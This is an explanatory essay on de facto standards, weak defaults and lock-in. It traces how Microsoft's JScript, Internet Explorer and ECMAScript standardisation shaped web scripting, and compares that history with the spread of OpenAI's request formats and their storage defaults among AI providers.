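# De facto standards and weak safety defaults, from JScript to AI interfaces

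## What do "de facto standard", "default" and "lock-in" mean?

A de facto standard is a technical convention that most people follow because others do, whether or not a standards body has approved it. Software depends on many such standards, which often come from whichever company had the most users when the convention formed. Some include settings that affect security or privacy. Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, is the usual example of a dominant product whose conventions stayed in use longer than their merits justified. AI companies now copy one another's interfaces in much the same way, which raises the question of whether a dominant AI interface could keep weak safety settings in use long after someone has built better ones.

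In the summer of 2003, Internet Explorer accounted for 95.4 percent of global browser usage, according to figures from the measurement firm OneStat.com in MacTech's *safari mozilla global usage share increases* (2003). Netscape had 2.5 percent, Mozilla 1.6 and Apple's Safari 0.25. A script has to find a piece of text on a page before it can change it, and Internet Explorer offered a shortcut for this, a list of everything on the page called `document.all`. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web, had specified a different command, `document.getElementById`. Internet Explorer accepted both. A page that used the shortcut worked for about nineteen in twenty visitors but could fail for the rest, and a developer who tested only in Internet Explorer would never see the failure.

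A developer at an AI company in 2026 might have to decide how customers' programs will send text to a new model. In 2023, OpenAI chose a format called Chat Completions, in which a program sends the name of a model and a list of messages, each labeled with its author's role. Thousands of programs already send requests in this format, so the easy choice is to accept them unchanged. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this. The sample program in DeepSeek's *Your First API Call* loads OpenAI's software library and changes the web address, access key and model name.

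### Formal and de facto standards

A formal standard is a specification that a standards body such as Ecma International, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has approved. A de facto standard needs no approval and sometimes has no written text. Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript at Netscape, wrote in *Add undetected document.all support*, a 2004 debate among Mozilla developers, "What works is often a de-facto standard." He gave the example of the earliest commands scripts used to handle web pages. The W3C never standardised them, but every browser had to support them, and developers of new browsers had to work out their exact behaviour by experiment.

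A technology can have a formal standard at one layer and a de facto standard at another. The core of JavaScript (its variables, loops and arithmetic) had a formal standard from 1997, ECMA-262, which Microsoft helped to write. `document.all` belonged to the browser features around that core, and no standards body had approved it. People who call JScript, Microsoft's version of JavaScript, an unratified language are confusing the two layers. Similarly, an AI request is usually sent as JSON, a text format that Ecma and the IETF have both standardised, over HTTP, an IETF standard. OpenAI invented the names and meanings of the fields inside the request.

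A de facto standard can also become a formal one. Adobe's PDF format was widely used for years before ISO approved it in 2008. In *Internet Explorer (document.all) Compatibility*, a request from about 2001, the user BryanZx asked Mozilla to support `document.all` as a way to beat Microsoft at its own game. The developers declined, then reversed their decision in 2004. WHATWG's *Obsolete features*, a chapter of the HTML Standard that the browser makers maintain, now requires every browser to provide `document.all`.

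A company can publish a specification and sign up partners without creating a formal standard, because the convention's authority may still come only from how many people use it. In January 2026 OpenAI began promoting Open Responses, a published specification based on its newer request format, Responses. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open Responses*, welcomed it as the vendor-neutral document he had most wanted, though he had hoped for one based on Chat Completions because so many products had already cloned that format. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* was less favourable, noting that competitors would have to adapt to OpenAI's approach if the format became the default.

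### APIs, file formats and protocols

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests one program can make of another. Fast Company Middle East gives the example of the iPhone, whose APIs let an app use the camera. The app's author can request a picture without knowing how the lens works. The request format is the structure of a single request, including its fields and their order.

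A file format is a way of storing data so that other software can load it. PDF is a file format for documents, and a model file format stores the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

A protocol is a set of rules for an exchange between programs, such as which program sends the first message and what counts as a valid reply. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI models to tools and data. An AI application might use it to list the actions a calendar service offers and then request one. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) places MCP in a layer of standards that is still forming, alongside several protocols that AI agents use to communicate with each other.

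The differences affect who has to act when a convention needs changing. The owner of an API can change it in a day, but this breaks customers' programs. Old files stay on disks for decades, so software that reads a format must keep supporting them. Changing a protocol requires changes at both ends of the connection.

Sometimes nobody has to change interfaces, because a compatibility layer translates one into another. Anthropic built one that accepts requests from OpenAI's software library. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* still recommended the company's own API for PDF processing, citations, extended thinking and prompt caching (the reuse of text the model has already processed). Such layers tend to support only the features that both interfaces share.

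### Defaults, and when they travel

A default is what a system does when nobody chooses a setting. Defaults matter because many people never choose. A safety default is one that affects how much harm a system can do or suffer, and here the term includes security and privacy defaults. A safety default is weak if it leaves people less protected than a workable alternative would.

OpenAI's storage setting is a small example of a default. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, the company stores replies from the newer format unless the developer adds `store: false`. Storage lets a later request pick up an earlier conversation, but a developer who has never heard of the setting leaves a copy of each reply on OpenAI's servers. For the older format, OpenAI stores replies by default for new accounts, which implies a different default for old ones. Two customers can therefore send identical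 requests and get different treatment, because the default comes from OpenAI's service rather than from the format.

A popular product, a convention that rivals must copy and a weak default are different things, though discussions of dominant technology often treat them as one. In 2003, Internet Explorer had a record share but lacked pop-up blocking, which Mozilla Firebird and Safari already offered, according to a news report quoted in *IE's Domination of Web Grows* (pbokelly, 2003). The missing protection was a weakness of a very popular product, and rivals did not have to copy it.

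With `document.all` they had less freedom, because existing pages relied on it and some of the people who had written them were long gone. Eich reported hearing from PC makers who refused to ship Mozilla-based browsers because pages written for Internet Explorer would appear broken, and customers' calls for help cost money. This is second-hand testimony from someone arguing for the change, though the motive it describes is plausible.

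Many scripts tested for `document.all` to detect Internet Explorer, and if they found it, they used other Microsoft features that Mozilla lacked. So when Mozilla's developers copied `document.all`, they made it work when a script used it but appear absent when a script checked for it. One of them then loaded more than 10,000 pages from roughly 565 sites with known `document.all` problems, and found that the change removed errors at 430 addresses. A second scan, of home pages only, showed less benefit. Of the 427 pages it completed, 18 triggered the new feature and only 2 were definitely repaired, since many of the others also depended on other Microsoft features.

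A weak default travels with a standard when a rival that copies the convention must also copy the default to keep existing pages, files or programs working. OpenAI's storage setting does not travel in this sense, because DeepSeek can answer requests in OpenAI's format and decide for itself what to keep. Suppose instead that a file format lets a file run program code as it opens. Software that refuses to run the code is safer but will fail to open some existing files, so a fully compatible program has to include the weakness.

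### What holds people in place

De facto standards arise and persist mainly because of three forces. The first is the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. As Internet Explorer gained users, web authors had more reason to test their pages only in that browser, which in turn gave users more reason to stay with it. Out-Law, a legal news service, warned at the time that the risk of developers ignoring Microsoft's rivals grew with Microsoft's share. In AI, the network effect comes largely from tools. DeepSeek accepts Anthropic's request format as well as OpenAI's, and its *Using the Anthropic API* attributes this to demand for the software that others have built around Anthropic's format.

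Switching costs are what a user must spend or give up to move to an alternative. They can be tiny, as when a developer switches an existing program to DeepSeek by editing a few settings. Moving from Chat Completions to Responses takes more work, although both formats belong to OpenAI. The program must send its requests to a new address and read the answer from a different place, and its author may have to rewrite the descriptions of any tools the model can call. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the economics, explains that switching costs give a seller power over the customers it already has, while network effects extend that power to other people.

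Backward compatibility is the ability of a new version to run what was made for the old one. It saves users the trouble of switching, but it also preserves mistakes. JavaScript's `getYear` command, for example, still returns the year minus 1900, which is 126 in 2026. A replacement without the flaw has existed for decades, but Ecma's JavaScript committee, TC39, keeps the old command in an annex for browsers.

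### A test for lock-in

Lock-in is the persistence of a choice after a better one is available, but persistence has many causes and only some of them deserve the name. A case counts when all of the following hold:

1. A better alternative exists.
2. The people concerned know about it.
3. They stay with the old option because switching costs too much, or because others are staying.

The annex that contains `getYear` is a clear case of lock-in. TC39's *Additional ECMAScript Features for Web Browsers* states that every feature it lists has at least one undesirable characteristic, and that the committee would remove them all if existing pages did not use them. The list includes `document.all`, with a separate rule that preserves Mozilla's trick from 2004.

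A single developer can also be locked in to a format. In *Introducing the Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one developer was reluctant to adopt the new format "unless Responses becomes an industry standard". The developer knew that OpenAI recommends it for all new projects and that, in the company's own tests, it made better use of cached text, which lowered costs. But other suppliers still used the old format, and the developer wanted to be able to swap an OpenAI model for one of Meta's with little trouble. Staying with the old format made it easier to leave OpenAI. Lock-in to a shared format can therefore weaken lock-in to a supplier, so the two should be considered separately.

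Being slow to switch does not by itself count as lock-in, because a developer may simply have no deadline. In March 2025, OpenAI called Chat Completions an industry standard and promised to support it indefinitely, in a passage that Willison quoted. OpenAI (2026) listed a new model, gpt-6.1-sol, in September 2026 and offered it through both formats. Nor does preferring the old format count as lock-in, since it may be perfectly good for someone who needs only plain text replies. People who don't know about an alternative do not meet the second condition. The 95.4 percent figure therefore cannot show how many people Internet Explorer had locked in, because some of those users had never heard of Firebird and others liked what they had.

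Some economists would apply a stricter test for lock-in. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separated three degrees of dependence on the past. In the first, the starting point shapes the outcome but nobody loses by it. In the second, people regret a choice that is costly to undo, though they could not have known better when they made it. Only the third involves an inefficient outcome that someone could have remedied, and Liebowitz and Margolis asked whether markets really produce such outcomes.

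The three-part test is looser, because it includes cases where switching isn't worth the expense or effort and everyone who stays is acting sensibly. It explains why a choice persists, but not whether anyone should have changed it. For safety defaults, that is often hard to judge by looking at the people who decide, because the harm can fall on others. For example, the author of an insecure web page would have to do the work of rewriting it, but its visitors bear most of the risk.

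## How did JScript become the standard for scripts on web pages?

In 1995, Netscape's browser had about 70 percent of usage. Bill Gates warned Microsoft's executives in a memo that a share that large let Netscape "determine which network extensions will catch on". The US Department of Justice later quoted the memo in court. JScript, Microsoft's version of JavaScript, began as an effort to copy Netscape closely enough that nobody would notice the difference. By 2002, Microsoft had more than 95 percent of usage and could itself determine which extensions caught on.

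### Copying a language without a specification

Brendan Eich wrote the first version of JavaScript at Netscape in ten days in May 1995. According to *JavaScript* (Wirfs-Brock and Eich, 2020), a history by two people who helped shape the language, Netscape wanted something simple for amateurs to use alongside Java, which was for professionals. The company released JavaScript in March 1996, with known bugs and no specification. Anyone who wanted to know exactly what a script should do had to run it in Netscape's browser and watch.

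Microsoft preferred its own language, Visual Basic. It hired Robert Welland in October 1995 to put scripting into Internet Explorer, but the Visual Basic team told him its part would take two years. Welland had seen JavaScript in Netscape's public test versions and began building an interpreter for it. After some internal argument, Microsoft decided to support both languages. It called its version of JavaScript "JScript" because Sun Microsystems owned the "JavaScript" trademark.

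Internet Explorer could win users only if pages written for Netscape worked in it. Shon Katzenberger and other Microsoft engineers therefore ran test versions of Internet Explorer 3 on thousands of websites that used scripts, and compared the results with Netscape 2 and 3. When they found a difference, Katzenberger had to work out what Netscape was doing and imitate it. They were surprised to find that Netscape let scripts in different frames, the separate panes into which an author could divide a page, exchange objects freely. Microsoft had isolated each frame's scripts from those in other frames, so it re-engineered its browser to allow the exchange. The history treats this as a compatibility problem rather than a security one, but Microsoft gave up a stricter design to match a more popular rival.

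Most of this account comes from an interview that Welland, Katzenberger and a colleague gave in 2018, more than twenty years later, but it fits what people said at the time. In 1996 Borland, a software company that had built its own version of JavaScript, complained of the same difficulty in matching Netscape. In *ECMAScript*, Vepsäläinen (2023) calls the contest between JavaScript and JScript one of "rival evolutions", an economists' term for a standards war in which both products stay compatible with what people already use.

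### The standard that Microsoft helped to write

Netscape and Sun had promised an open standard when they announced JavaScript, but they needed a standards body to develop it. The W3C's leaders did not want a programming language on the web, and the IETF dealt mainly with protocols and data formats. Netscape and Sun also feared that Microsoft would steer any standard towards Visual Basic. They chose Ecma, which had already published a standard for Windows interfaces over Microsoft's objections.

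Thirty people came to the committee's first meeting, at Netscape's offices on 21 and 22 November 1996. Netscape and Borland handed out draft specifications. Thomas Reardon, who led the Internet Explorer team, stalled by holding up a document and saying that Microsoft hadn't had time to copy it. Welland thought Microsoft's draft was too poor to show anyone, but he thought Netscape's was inadequate too and did not want it to become the only basis for the standard. He spent the night at a colleague's house rewriting Microsoft's draft, setting out what the language should do in numbered steps.

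The other delegates liked the result. They agreed to merge all three companies' drafts, using Microsoft's as the base because it was a Word file, which suited Ecma's editors. Netscape had written its draft in FrameMaker. The choice gave Microsoft limited control, because features that all three versions shared went into the first draft without dispute, and each company's own extensions went into an appendix.

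Guy Steele of Sun, who soon took over as editor, would ask how the language behaved in some obscure case. If Eich and Katzenberger didn't know, or disagreed, each would try it in his own company's program. If the results matched, that behavior became the rule. Otherwise they talked until they agreed. Much of the formal standard therefore carefully recorded the de facto one, including its mistakes.

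One of those mistakes was the `==` operator, which tests whether two values are equal. JavaScript converted values before comparing them, so the text `"404"` equalled the number 404, as some Netscape staff had requested. But the number 1 then equalled both `"1"` and `"1.0"`, although those two pieces of text did not equal each other. Eich removed most of the conversions in a new version of JavaScript and hoped that the standard would do the same. Katzenberger successfully argued that the change would break too many existing pages, and Eich put the conversions back. Microsoft was not yet dominant, since Internet Explorer had only about a fifth of browser usage in early 1997, so the pages already written for Netscape were enough to preserve the flaw.

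Ecma's members approved the first edition, ES1, in June 1997. The second edition, in August 1998, mostly made corrections for ISO's approval, and the third, in December 1999, added features such as error handling. Ecma therefore formally ratified the core language that JScript implemented, working from a base document that Microsoft had supplied.

At the committee's meeting in July 1997, Scott Wiltamuth of Microsoft presented a pledge that the company would implement every ECMAScript standard Ecma approved, submit its own extensions to Ecma before shipping them, and label any that Ecma had not yet approved. At the same meeting, another Microsoft employee proposed conditional compilation, which let an author include code that only some browsers would run. Microsoft shipped the feature that October in Internet Explorer 4. It had kept its promise to submit the feature first, and the pledge did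 not require it to wait for the committee's decision. The committee postponed the proposal in 1999 and never adopted it.

Existing pages could also force late changes to the standard. In November 1999, Microsoft found that rewriting a command for replacing text to match the final draft of the third edition broke several websites, including microsoft.com. The committee changed the draft to match what Microsoft's browser already did.

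### What nobody had ratified

At the first meeting, Reardon had recommended leaving the browser's object model to the W3C. The object model is the set of objects through which a script reads and changes a page, such as its buttons, paragraphs and images. The committee agreed. Wirfs-Brock and Eich consider this decision essential to the committee's early success, because the two companies' core languages were very similar while their object models were very different. But the decision left the most visible part of web scripting without a standard just as both companies were expanding it. The W3C did not publish its first Document Object Model until October 1998, a year after Internet Explorer 4.

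Microsoft's pledge covered only ECMAScript, so it did not apply to most of what the company added to its browser. The additions had very different fates:

| Microsoft's addition | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| `document.all` | Listed everything on the page | Mozilla copied it in disguise, and the HTML Standard now requires it |
| `innerHTML` | Let a script read or replace part of a page as text | Rivals copied it, and the HTML Standard now defines it |
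| `attachEvent` | Ran a function when the user clicked, typed and so on | The W3C standardised a different command, which Microsoft adopted in 2011 |
| XMLHTTP, through `ActiveXObject` | Fetched data without reloading the page | Mozilla copied it as `XMLHttpRequest`, and the W3C began standardising that in 2006 |
| Conditional compilation | Hid code for Internet Explorer inside comments | No major rival adopted it, and Microsoft dropped it from Internet Explorer 11's standards mode |

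One of Microsoft's good ideas was XMLHTTP, which it developed for the web version of its Outlook email program so that a page could load once and then fetch new messages as they arrived. Google later used the technique in Gmail and Google Maps, and it became the basis of most interactive websites. A large drawback for rivals was that scripts reached XMLHTTP through ActiveX, a system for running Windows components from web pages that later became a notorious security problem. Mozilla's developers built the feature directly into their browser, which let them copy it without the risky way Microsoft had delivered it.

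### One click, written twice

Suppose that a page has a button, and its author wants to show the button's name when somebody clicks it. In Internet Explorer 5, which came out in 1999, the author could write:

```js
button.attachEvent("onclick", function () {
  alert(window.event.srcElement.id);
});
```

The W3C's version, which it finalised in November 2000, looks like this:

```js
button.addEventListener("click", function (event) {
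  alert(event.target.id);
}, false);
```

Both programs do the same thing, but almost none of the names match. Microsoft's version uses `onclick` for the event and `srcElement` for the clicked button, where the W3C's uses `click` and `target`. Microsoft's version also reads the details of the click from a variable belonging to the whole window, while the W3C's receives them directly. The final `false` in the W3C's version sets the order in which nested parts of the page respond, which Microsoft's command did not let programmers choose.

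Netscape 6 did not support `attachEvent`, so the first program would stop there with an error. The second would fail in Internet Explorer 5 to 8. Careful authors checked which command the browser supported and supplied code for both commands. From the mid-2000s, libraries such as jQuery acted as compatibility layers between browsers by doing this check automatically.

No finished standard existed when Microsoft introduced `attachEvent`. Microsoft's later delay is harder to defend. The W3C had finished its standard by the time Internet Explorer 6 appeared in 2001, but the browser still lacked the standard command, and Microsoft took another ten years to add it.

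### From 5 percent to 96

Nobody could count every browser, so each estimate of market share depended on which websites the company making it could observe. On one day a month, AdKnowledge recorded which browser loaded each online advertisement it delivered. Its figures appear in *The Success of Microsoft's Effort to Maximize Internet Explorer's Usage Share*, from the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2006), an online copy of part of the court's 1999 findings in the antitrust case against Microsoft. AdKnowledge's figures slightly understated Internet Explorer's share by 1998, because the internet provider AOL kept temporary copies of pages on its servers. When AOL's subscribers, who mostly used Internet Explorer, returned to a page, AdKnowledge often missed the visit.

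WebSideStory's StatMarket service counted visitors to its customers' sites. InternetNews' *IE Increases Browser Share Lead* reported that the service covered more than 114,000 sites. The report is undated, but its mix of browser versions suggests 1999. Bekker (2002), in *WebSideStory*, gave the service's later figures. OneStat produced separate estimates, including those in Neowin's *IE takes over 95% of browser market, drops a bit* (2002).

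| Date | Internet Explorer | Netscape | Origin of the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | about 5% | over 80% | Estimates that Microsoft used | US District Court |
| January 1997 | 20% | 77% | AdKnowledge | US District Court |
| August 1998 | 49% | 48% | AdKnowledge | US District Court |
| August 1999 (probable year) | 75.3% | 24.7% | StatMarket | InternetNews |
| August 2001 | 87% | 13% | StatMarket | Bekker |
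| June 2002 | 95.3% | 3.4% | OneStat | Neowin |
| August 2002 | 96% | 3.4% | StatMarket | Bekker |

Internet Explorer's exact peak share is uncertain. OneStat had recorded 96.6 percent earlier in 2002, while W3Schools, a site that teaches web programming, saw 93 percent that October, according to InternetNews' *IE Continues to Gain in Browser Wars*. These counts also relied on the name each browser sent when it requested a page, and some rivals could identify themselves as Internet Explorer to get into sites that blocked other browsers. Still, the counts were all above 90 percent, and the share stayed above that level until the winter of 2004–05, according to *IE Usage Falls Below 90 Percent in Both Major Surveys* (Bekker, 2005).

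Internet Explorer's share rose further than Microsoft had predicted. The company's data showed that 62 percent of new internet connections in the six months to February 1998 used the browser. If new users had kept choosing it at that rate and existing users had not switched browsers, its overall share would have levelled off at about 62 percent. Microsoft's best model accordingly predicted 60 to 68 percent by early 2001. StatMarket put the share at 87 percent that August, so Internet Explorer must have taken a much larger share of new users after 1998, won over many of Netscape's existing users, or both.

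### What the courts found about Windows

As late as June 1995, Microsoft planned to sell its browser separately from Windows 95. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact*, it changed its mind because executives saw Netscape's browser as a threat to Windows. If developers wrote programs that ran inside a browser, customers would have less reason to care which operating system they used. From July 1995, Microsoft included Internet Explorer with Windows and forbade PC makers to remove it.

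PC makers could still add Netscape's browser, Navigator, but a second browser meant more testing and more confused customers, whose support calls the makers paid for. Microsoft then made its own browser harder to remove by putting browser code in the same files as code that Windows needed, so deleting those files would cripple the computer.

James Allchin, a senior Microsoft executive, had pressed for closer integration of the company's browser with Windows in December 1996. He doubted that an equally good browser, even a free one, could beat one with 80 percent of the market, because "once people are used to a product it is hard to change them". Since people were locked in to a rival's browser, Allchin wanted to make use of their existing lock-in to Windows.

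The court accepted that Internet Explorer had to improve before it could win. By late 1996, an average user could not see much difference between it and Navigator. But Internet Explorer's growth accelerated months before Microsoft released version 4, the first to beat Navigator in many reviews. Even in 1998, according to an internal presentation, many customers saw no strong reason to switch. The judge concluded that quality alone would have produced a much smaller and slower rise.

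He found that including a free browser with Windows probably helped, but that PC makers could still meet the demand for Navigator, which remained higher than demand for Internet Explorer until well into 1998. The outcome also depended on Microsoft's restrictions on PC makers and its deals with internet providers. Microsoft had exclusive arrangements with fourteen of the fifteen largest providers in North America, including AOL.

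Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee, disputed part of this story. He used surveys in which Navigator's share held steady at about 55 percent for most of 1997, while Internet Explorer took users from smaller browsers. AdKnowledge's data showed Navigator falling from 75 to 56 percent over the same months. The judge gave the surveys no weight, because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft's own executives still believed that Navigator's share had once exceeded 80 percent.

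In June 2001, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. It ruled against most of Microsoft's restrictions on PC makers. It also ruled against the company for mixing browser and Windows code and for removing Internet Explorer from the list of programs that users could uninstall. It did not hold Microsoft liable for making Windows 98 sometimes open Internet Explorer when the user had chosen another browser, because the government had not answered the company's technical reasons.

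The appeals court also reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, and set aside a ruling that tying the browser to Windows was automatically illegal, as LexPlug's *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* explains. It cancelled the order to break up the company as well. The courts therefore condemned particular methods of bundling rather than bundling in general.

The trial ended in June 1999, but its best usage data stopped in the summer of 1998, when the two browsers were about level. The findings explain how Microsoft caught up, but not how it went from half the market to nearly all of it. Netscape's decline after AOL bought it is part of the reason. Wirfs-Brock and Eich note that browsers did not update themselves in those years, and that many people got a new one only when they bought a computer or a new version of their operating system. This may also have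 helped Microsoft, because Windows came with Internet Explorer.

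## Did JScript's dominance freeze web scripting for a decade?

After winning most of the market, Microsoft mostly stopped improving its browser. The JavaScript standard also stalled. Ecma approved ES3 on 16 December 1999 and ES5 on 3 December 2009, and never published a fourth edition. Microsoft's dominance explains only part of this delay, because the committee spent most of the decade on two designs it could not finish.

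Internet Explorer 6 came out in 2001, and Microsoft released version 7 on 18 October 2006 (Microsoft, 2006). Each browser's script engine changed very little in these years. According to Wirfs-Brock and Eich, one developer maintained it part-time for most of the decade.

Dean Hachamovitch, who ran the Internet Explorer team, defended the five-year gap in Creative Bloq's interview *Dean Hachamovitch*. He said customers had asked for better security in 2003, so Microsoft worked on a Windows XP update, Service Pack 2, before turning to version 7. This doesn't explain the two years before 2003. SitePoint's *IE6 is 10 Today* gives a less flattering explanation: Microsoft expected the future to lie in Windows programs that used the internet, announced that version 6 would be its last standalone browser, and disbanded the team. Slivka (2022), who had started the Internet Explorer project in 1994,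 made a similar complaint in *Internet Explorer Has Officially Retired*, blaming Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, for caring only about Windows.

### JavaScript 2.0, 1999 to 2003

Work on a fourth edition, ES4, began before the third was finished. JavaScript's designers had meant it for short scripts, but some committee members now wanted a language for large programs written by several people. In February 1999, Waldemar Horwat of Netscape presented a design called JavaScript 2.0, which had classes and packages for organising code, as well as optional types. A programmer could use a type to declare that a variable called `price` must hold a number, and the browser would not store text in it.

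Horwat did not try to keep every old script working, because "full backwards compatibility would be rather painful". He suggested that browsers include more than one compiler and choose between them by language version.

In January 2000 Microsoft was keen on a new edition and asked the committee to cut features so that Ecma could publish it by December. It wanted the edition to add types and keep old scripts working. But in June it announced .NET, a platform for writing desktop and server programs, and soon afterwards previewed JScript.NET, which had many of the features planned for ES4 and did not run in Internet Explorer. In August, Horwat met Herman Venter of Microsoft privately, and they went through 43 issues and disagreements. Venter wanted to freeze the language in a form that suited .NET, while Horwat feared it was turning into a poor copy of C#, Microsoft's main language for the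 platform.

Wirfs-Brock and Eich call the JScript.NET announcement "the beginning of the end". Microsoft moved staff from open browser technologies to its own products, which it hoped would replace them. Netscape, which now belonged to AOL, had less than 14 percent of browser usage and was losing staff. Venter attended his last meeting in June 2002. On 15 July 2003, AOL said it was disbanding Netscape and laying off most of Netscape's employees, including Horwat. Horwat resigned as editor that week, and the committee suspended work on ES4.

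Macromedia, the company behind the Flash plug-in, still borrowed from the drafts for its scripting language, ActionScript. But Auth0's *The Real Story Behind ECMAScript 4* (2017) points out that the drafts were not detailed enough for two companies to build compatible versions, so ActionScript and JScript.NET could not run each other's programs.

### ES4 again, 2004 to 2008

Eich, by then at Mozilla, returned to the committee in June 2004 after six years away. He worried that Flash and Microsoft's products would displace the open web. The committee dropped Horwat's draft as too broad and promised a new fourth edition (ES4) within twelve months. It spent much of the next year on E4X, an extension for handling XML, and did not start serious work on ES4 until October 2005.

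The new design team came mainly from Mozilla, Adobe (which had bought Macromedia) and two universities. It also grew ambitious. By 2007 it had approved 54 proposals and was defining the language by writing a working interpreter in Standard ML, a language from academic research.

Microsoft had moved responsibility for JScript to its office in Hyderabad, and its representative, Pratap Lakshman, contributed little at first. In *ES4 News and Opinion*, Eich cites July 2006 notes in which Lakshman said that the next major version of Internet Explorer after 7 would implement ES4. In January 2007, Lakshman asked managers at headquarters what position he should take. One of them showed his message to Allen Wirfs-Brock, an expert on similar languages who knew little about JavaScript. After several days of study, Wirfs-Brock concluded that the committee would probably never finish ES4, and that ES4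 would disrupt the web if it were finished.

He doubted that his managers would spend money on a browser problem, so he gave them a commercial reason. ES4 drew heavily on ActionScript, and if it succeeded, Adobe could become a serious competitor to .NET. The managers told him to go ahead. Eich suspected at the time that Microsoft was protecting its own products, and the memo shows that he was at least partly right.

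Douglas Crockford of Yahoo also had technical doubts about ES4. On 15 March 2007, Microsoft and Yahoo proposed that the committee maintain ES3 and leave larger changes to a separate language. They argued that ES4 was "as different from ECMAScript 3rd Edition as C++ is from C". After a tense meeting, the committee let them work on a small revision, ES3.1, while the other members continued with ES4.

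The argument became public that autumn. *Mozilla, Microsoft Drawing Sabers Over Next JavaScript* (Webster, 2007) reports that Chris Wilson of the Internet Explorer team wrote that a revolution in the language would be best done with "an entirely new language". In *Open letter to Chris Wilson*, Eich (2007) accused him of repeating falsehoods about how the committee had treated dissenters. In remarks that Auth0 quotes, Crockford called Microsoft's position extreme but thought that ES4's designers had caused the split by refusing to consider other opinions.

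The design also had problems unrelated to Microsoft. In February 2008, two Adobe designers asked to postpone a long list of features they considered "strange, unproven, or costly". In March the team found basic flaws in packages, and in May people identified problems with namespaces.

Namespaces were meant to let a program hide parts of an object. In ES3, any script that can reach an object can read and change its contents by name. ES4 would have given each item a two-part name, so only code with access to the right namespace could find it. But programmers would normally have written only the second part, leaving the browser to work out which namespace they meant. Dave Herman, one of ES4's designers, described the resulting problems in *The death of namespaces* (calculist, 2008) and said he was glad the feature had gone. In *Understanding reasons for Harmony*, Eich told Aaron, a disappointed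 developer, that nobody had designed a solution and that the team was "out of time and complexity budget".

Adobe withdrew in June 2008, and the committee abandoned ES4 at a meeting in Oslo in July. The announcement, Eich's *ECMAScript Harmony* (2008), called packages and namespaces "unsound for the Web". The committee would finish ES3.1 first and then plan a larger edition together.

### The small revision becomes ES5

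Work on ES3.1 had started with a list of every way in which JScript departed from ES3. Wirfs-Brock asked Lakshman to compile it because Internet Explorer had a reputation for ignoring standards. The list ran to 87 pages and included test results for Internet Explorer, Firefox, Opera and Safari. It led to a rule of thumb that where three of the four browsers agreed, the standard should follow them.

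The revision's designers also wanted to correct old mistakes, which was harder because existing pages relied on them. Their solution was strict mode, which an author turns on by putting a short piece of text at the top of a script:

```js
"use strict";
var total = 0;
totl = 5;
```

The third line misspells `total`. A browser that supports strict mode stops there with an error. An older browser treats the first line as text that does nothing and silently creates a second variable called `totl`. Strict mode also removed some features that made programs less secure. Programmers had to turn it on themselves, because making it the default would have broken old pages.

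Even small changes to the language could break existing websites. In August 2009, Apple found that one broke several of its own sites and NASA's, so the committee removed it. Ecma's members approved the new edition by 19 votes to 2. The votes against came from IBM, which objected to the lack of decimal arithmetic, and Intel, which had not had time to finish checking for intellectual property problems. The committee had already renamed the edition ES5 because the publicity around the failed ES4 would have made "fourth edition" confusing.

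Microsoft had shown little interest in the language for years, but it backed the revision that ended the gap. Both of the revision's editors, first Lakshman and then Wirfs-Brock, worked for Microsoft.

### Browser game theory

Eich came to believe that browser makers had very little freedom to improve the web on their own. He called this "browser game theory", and Wirfs-Brock and Eich list four constraints:

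- A change that breaks existing pages can drive users away, even if it fixes a bug.
- A new browser must support what is already on the web.
- A new feature is wasted if only one browser has it.
- The first browser to try something new may lose users.

Eich thought the result was probably a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone. Suppose a browser with a tenth of all users adds a useful feature. An author who relies on it must write the page twice or lose most of the audience, so most authors ignore it. The browser's maker then gains nothing from the work, and other makers have no reason to copy the feature.

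Mozilla unintentionally tested this by adding features to Firefox that other browsers lacked. Few sites used E4X, which only Firefox implemented. In October 2006, Firefox 2 added `let`, which creates a variable that exists in only one part of a program, and generators, which are functions that can pause and continue later. Both had little use outside Firefox extensions.

E4X is weak evidence, because most programmers may not have wanted it. The history of `let` is stronger evidence. `let` became an ordinary part of the language after the 2015 edition included a version of it and every major browser added support. Programmers evidently liked the idea, but they could not use it on public pages while only Firefox had it.

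Microsoft's XMLHTTP, which fetched data without reloading the page, is a partial exception because it started in one browser and spread to the rest. But Microsoft's browser had most of the users, and a script could check whether XMLHTTP was available before using it, whereas an old browser could not run any of a script that contained `let`. The third constraint is therefore strongest for small browsers and for new syntax. Google had a similar problem with Dart, a language it introduced in 2011 as a better choice for web programs. It never included Dart in a stable release of Chrome, and no other browser maker adopted it.

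Microsoft had about 95 percent of browser users, so it was the only company that could have introduced a feature alone and expected web authors to use it. It had little reason to, because better web pages would have made Windows programs less necessary.

### How much of the freeze was Microsoft's doing?

ES5 is the best evidence against blaming market share alone. Serious work on it began in January 2008 and took less than two years, and Internet Explorer still had 63 percent of usage when Ecma approved it. A committee could evidently produce a new edition while one browser was dominant, if the edition was small enough. Fear of breaking old pages shaped ES5 throughout but didn't stop it either.

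Ambition and the disagreement over types explain more of the missing edition. Horwat and Venter could not agree on how types should work in 2000, and types gave the later team years of trouble too. Cormac Flanagan, who worked on them, said in 2019 that researchers had still not solved some of the problems. He called the lack of agreement on the committee "problematic" but "never fatal". But two Adobe designers, Jeff Dyer and Lars Hansen, said that ES3.1's supporters had been stalling ES4, which helped convince the two of them that nobody would finish it.

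These recollections come from Wirfs-Brock and Eich, who had argued on opposite sides. That makes their agreement about ES4's technical flaws more credible, although the conclusion also suits them both. Wirfs-Brock admits that by June 2008 he was worried that Microsoft, his employer, would start supporting ES4 for business reasons, because its opposition made it look hostile to the web.

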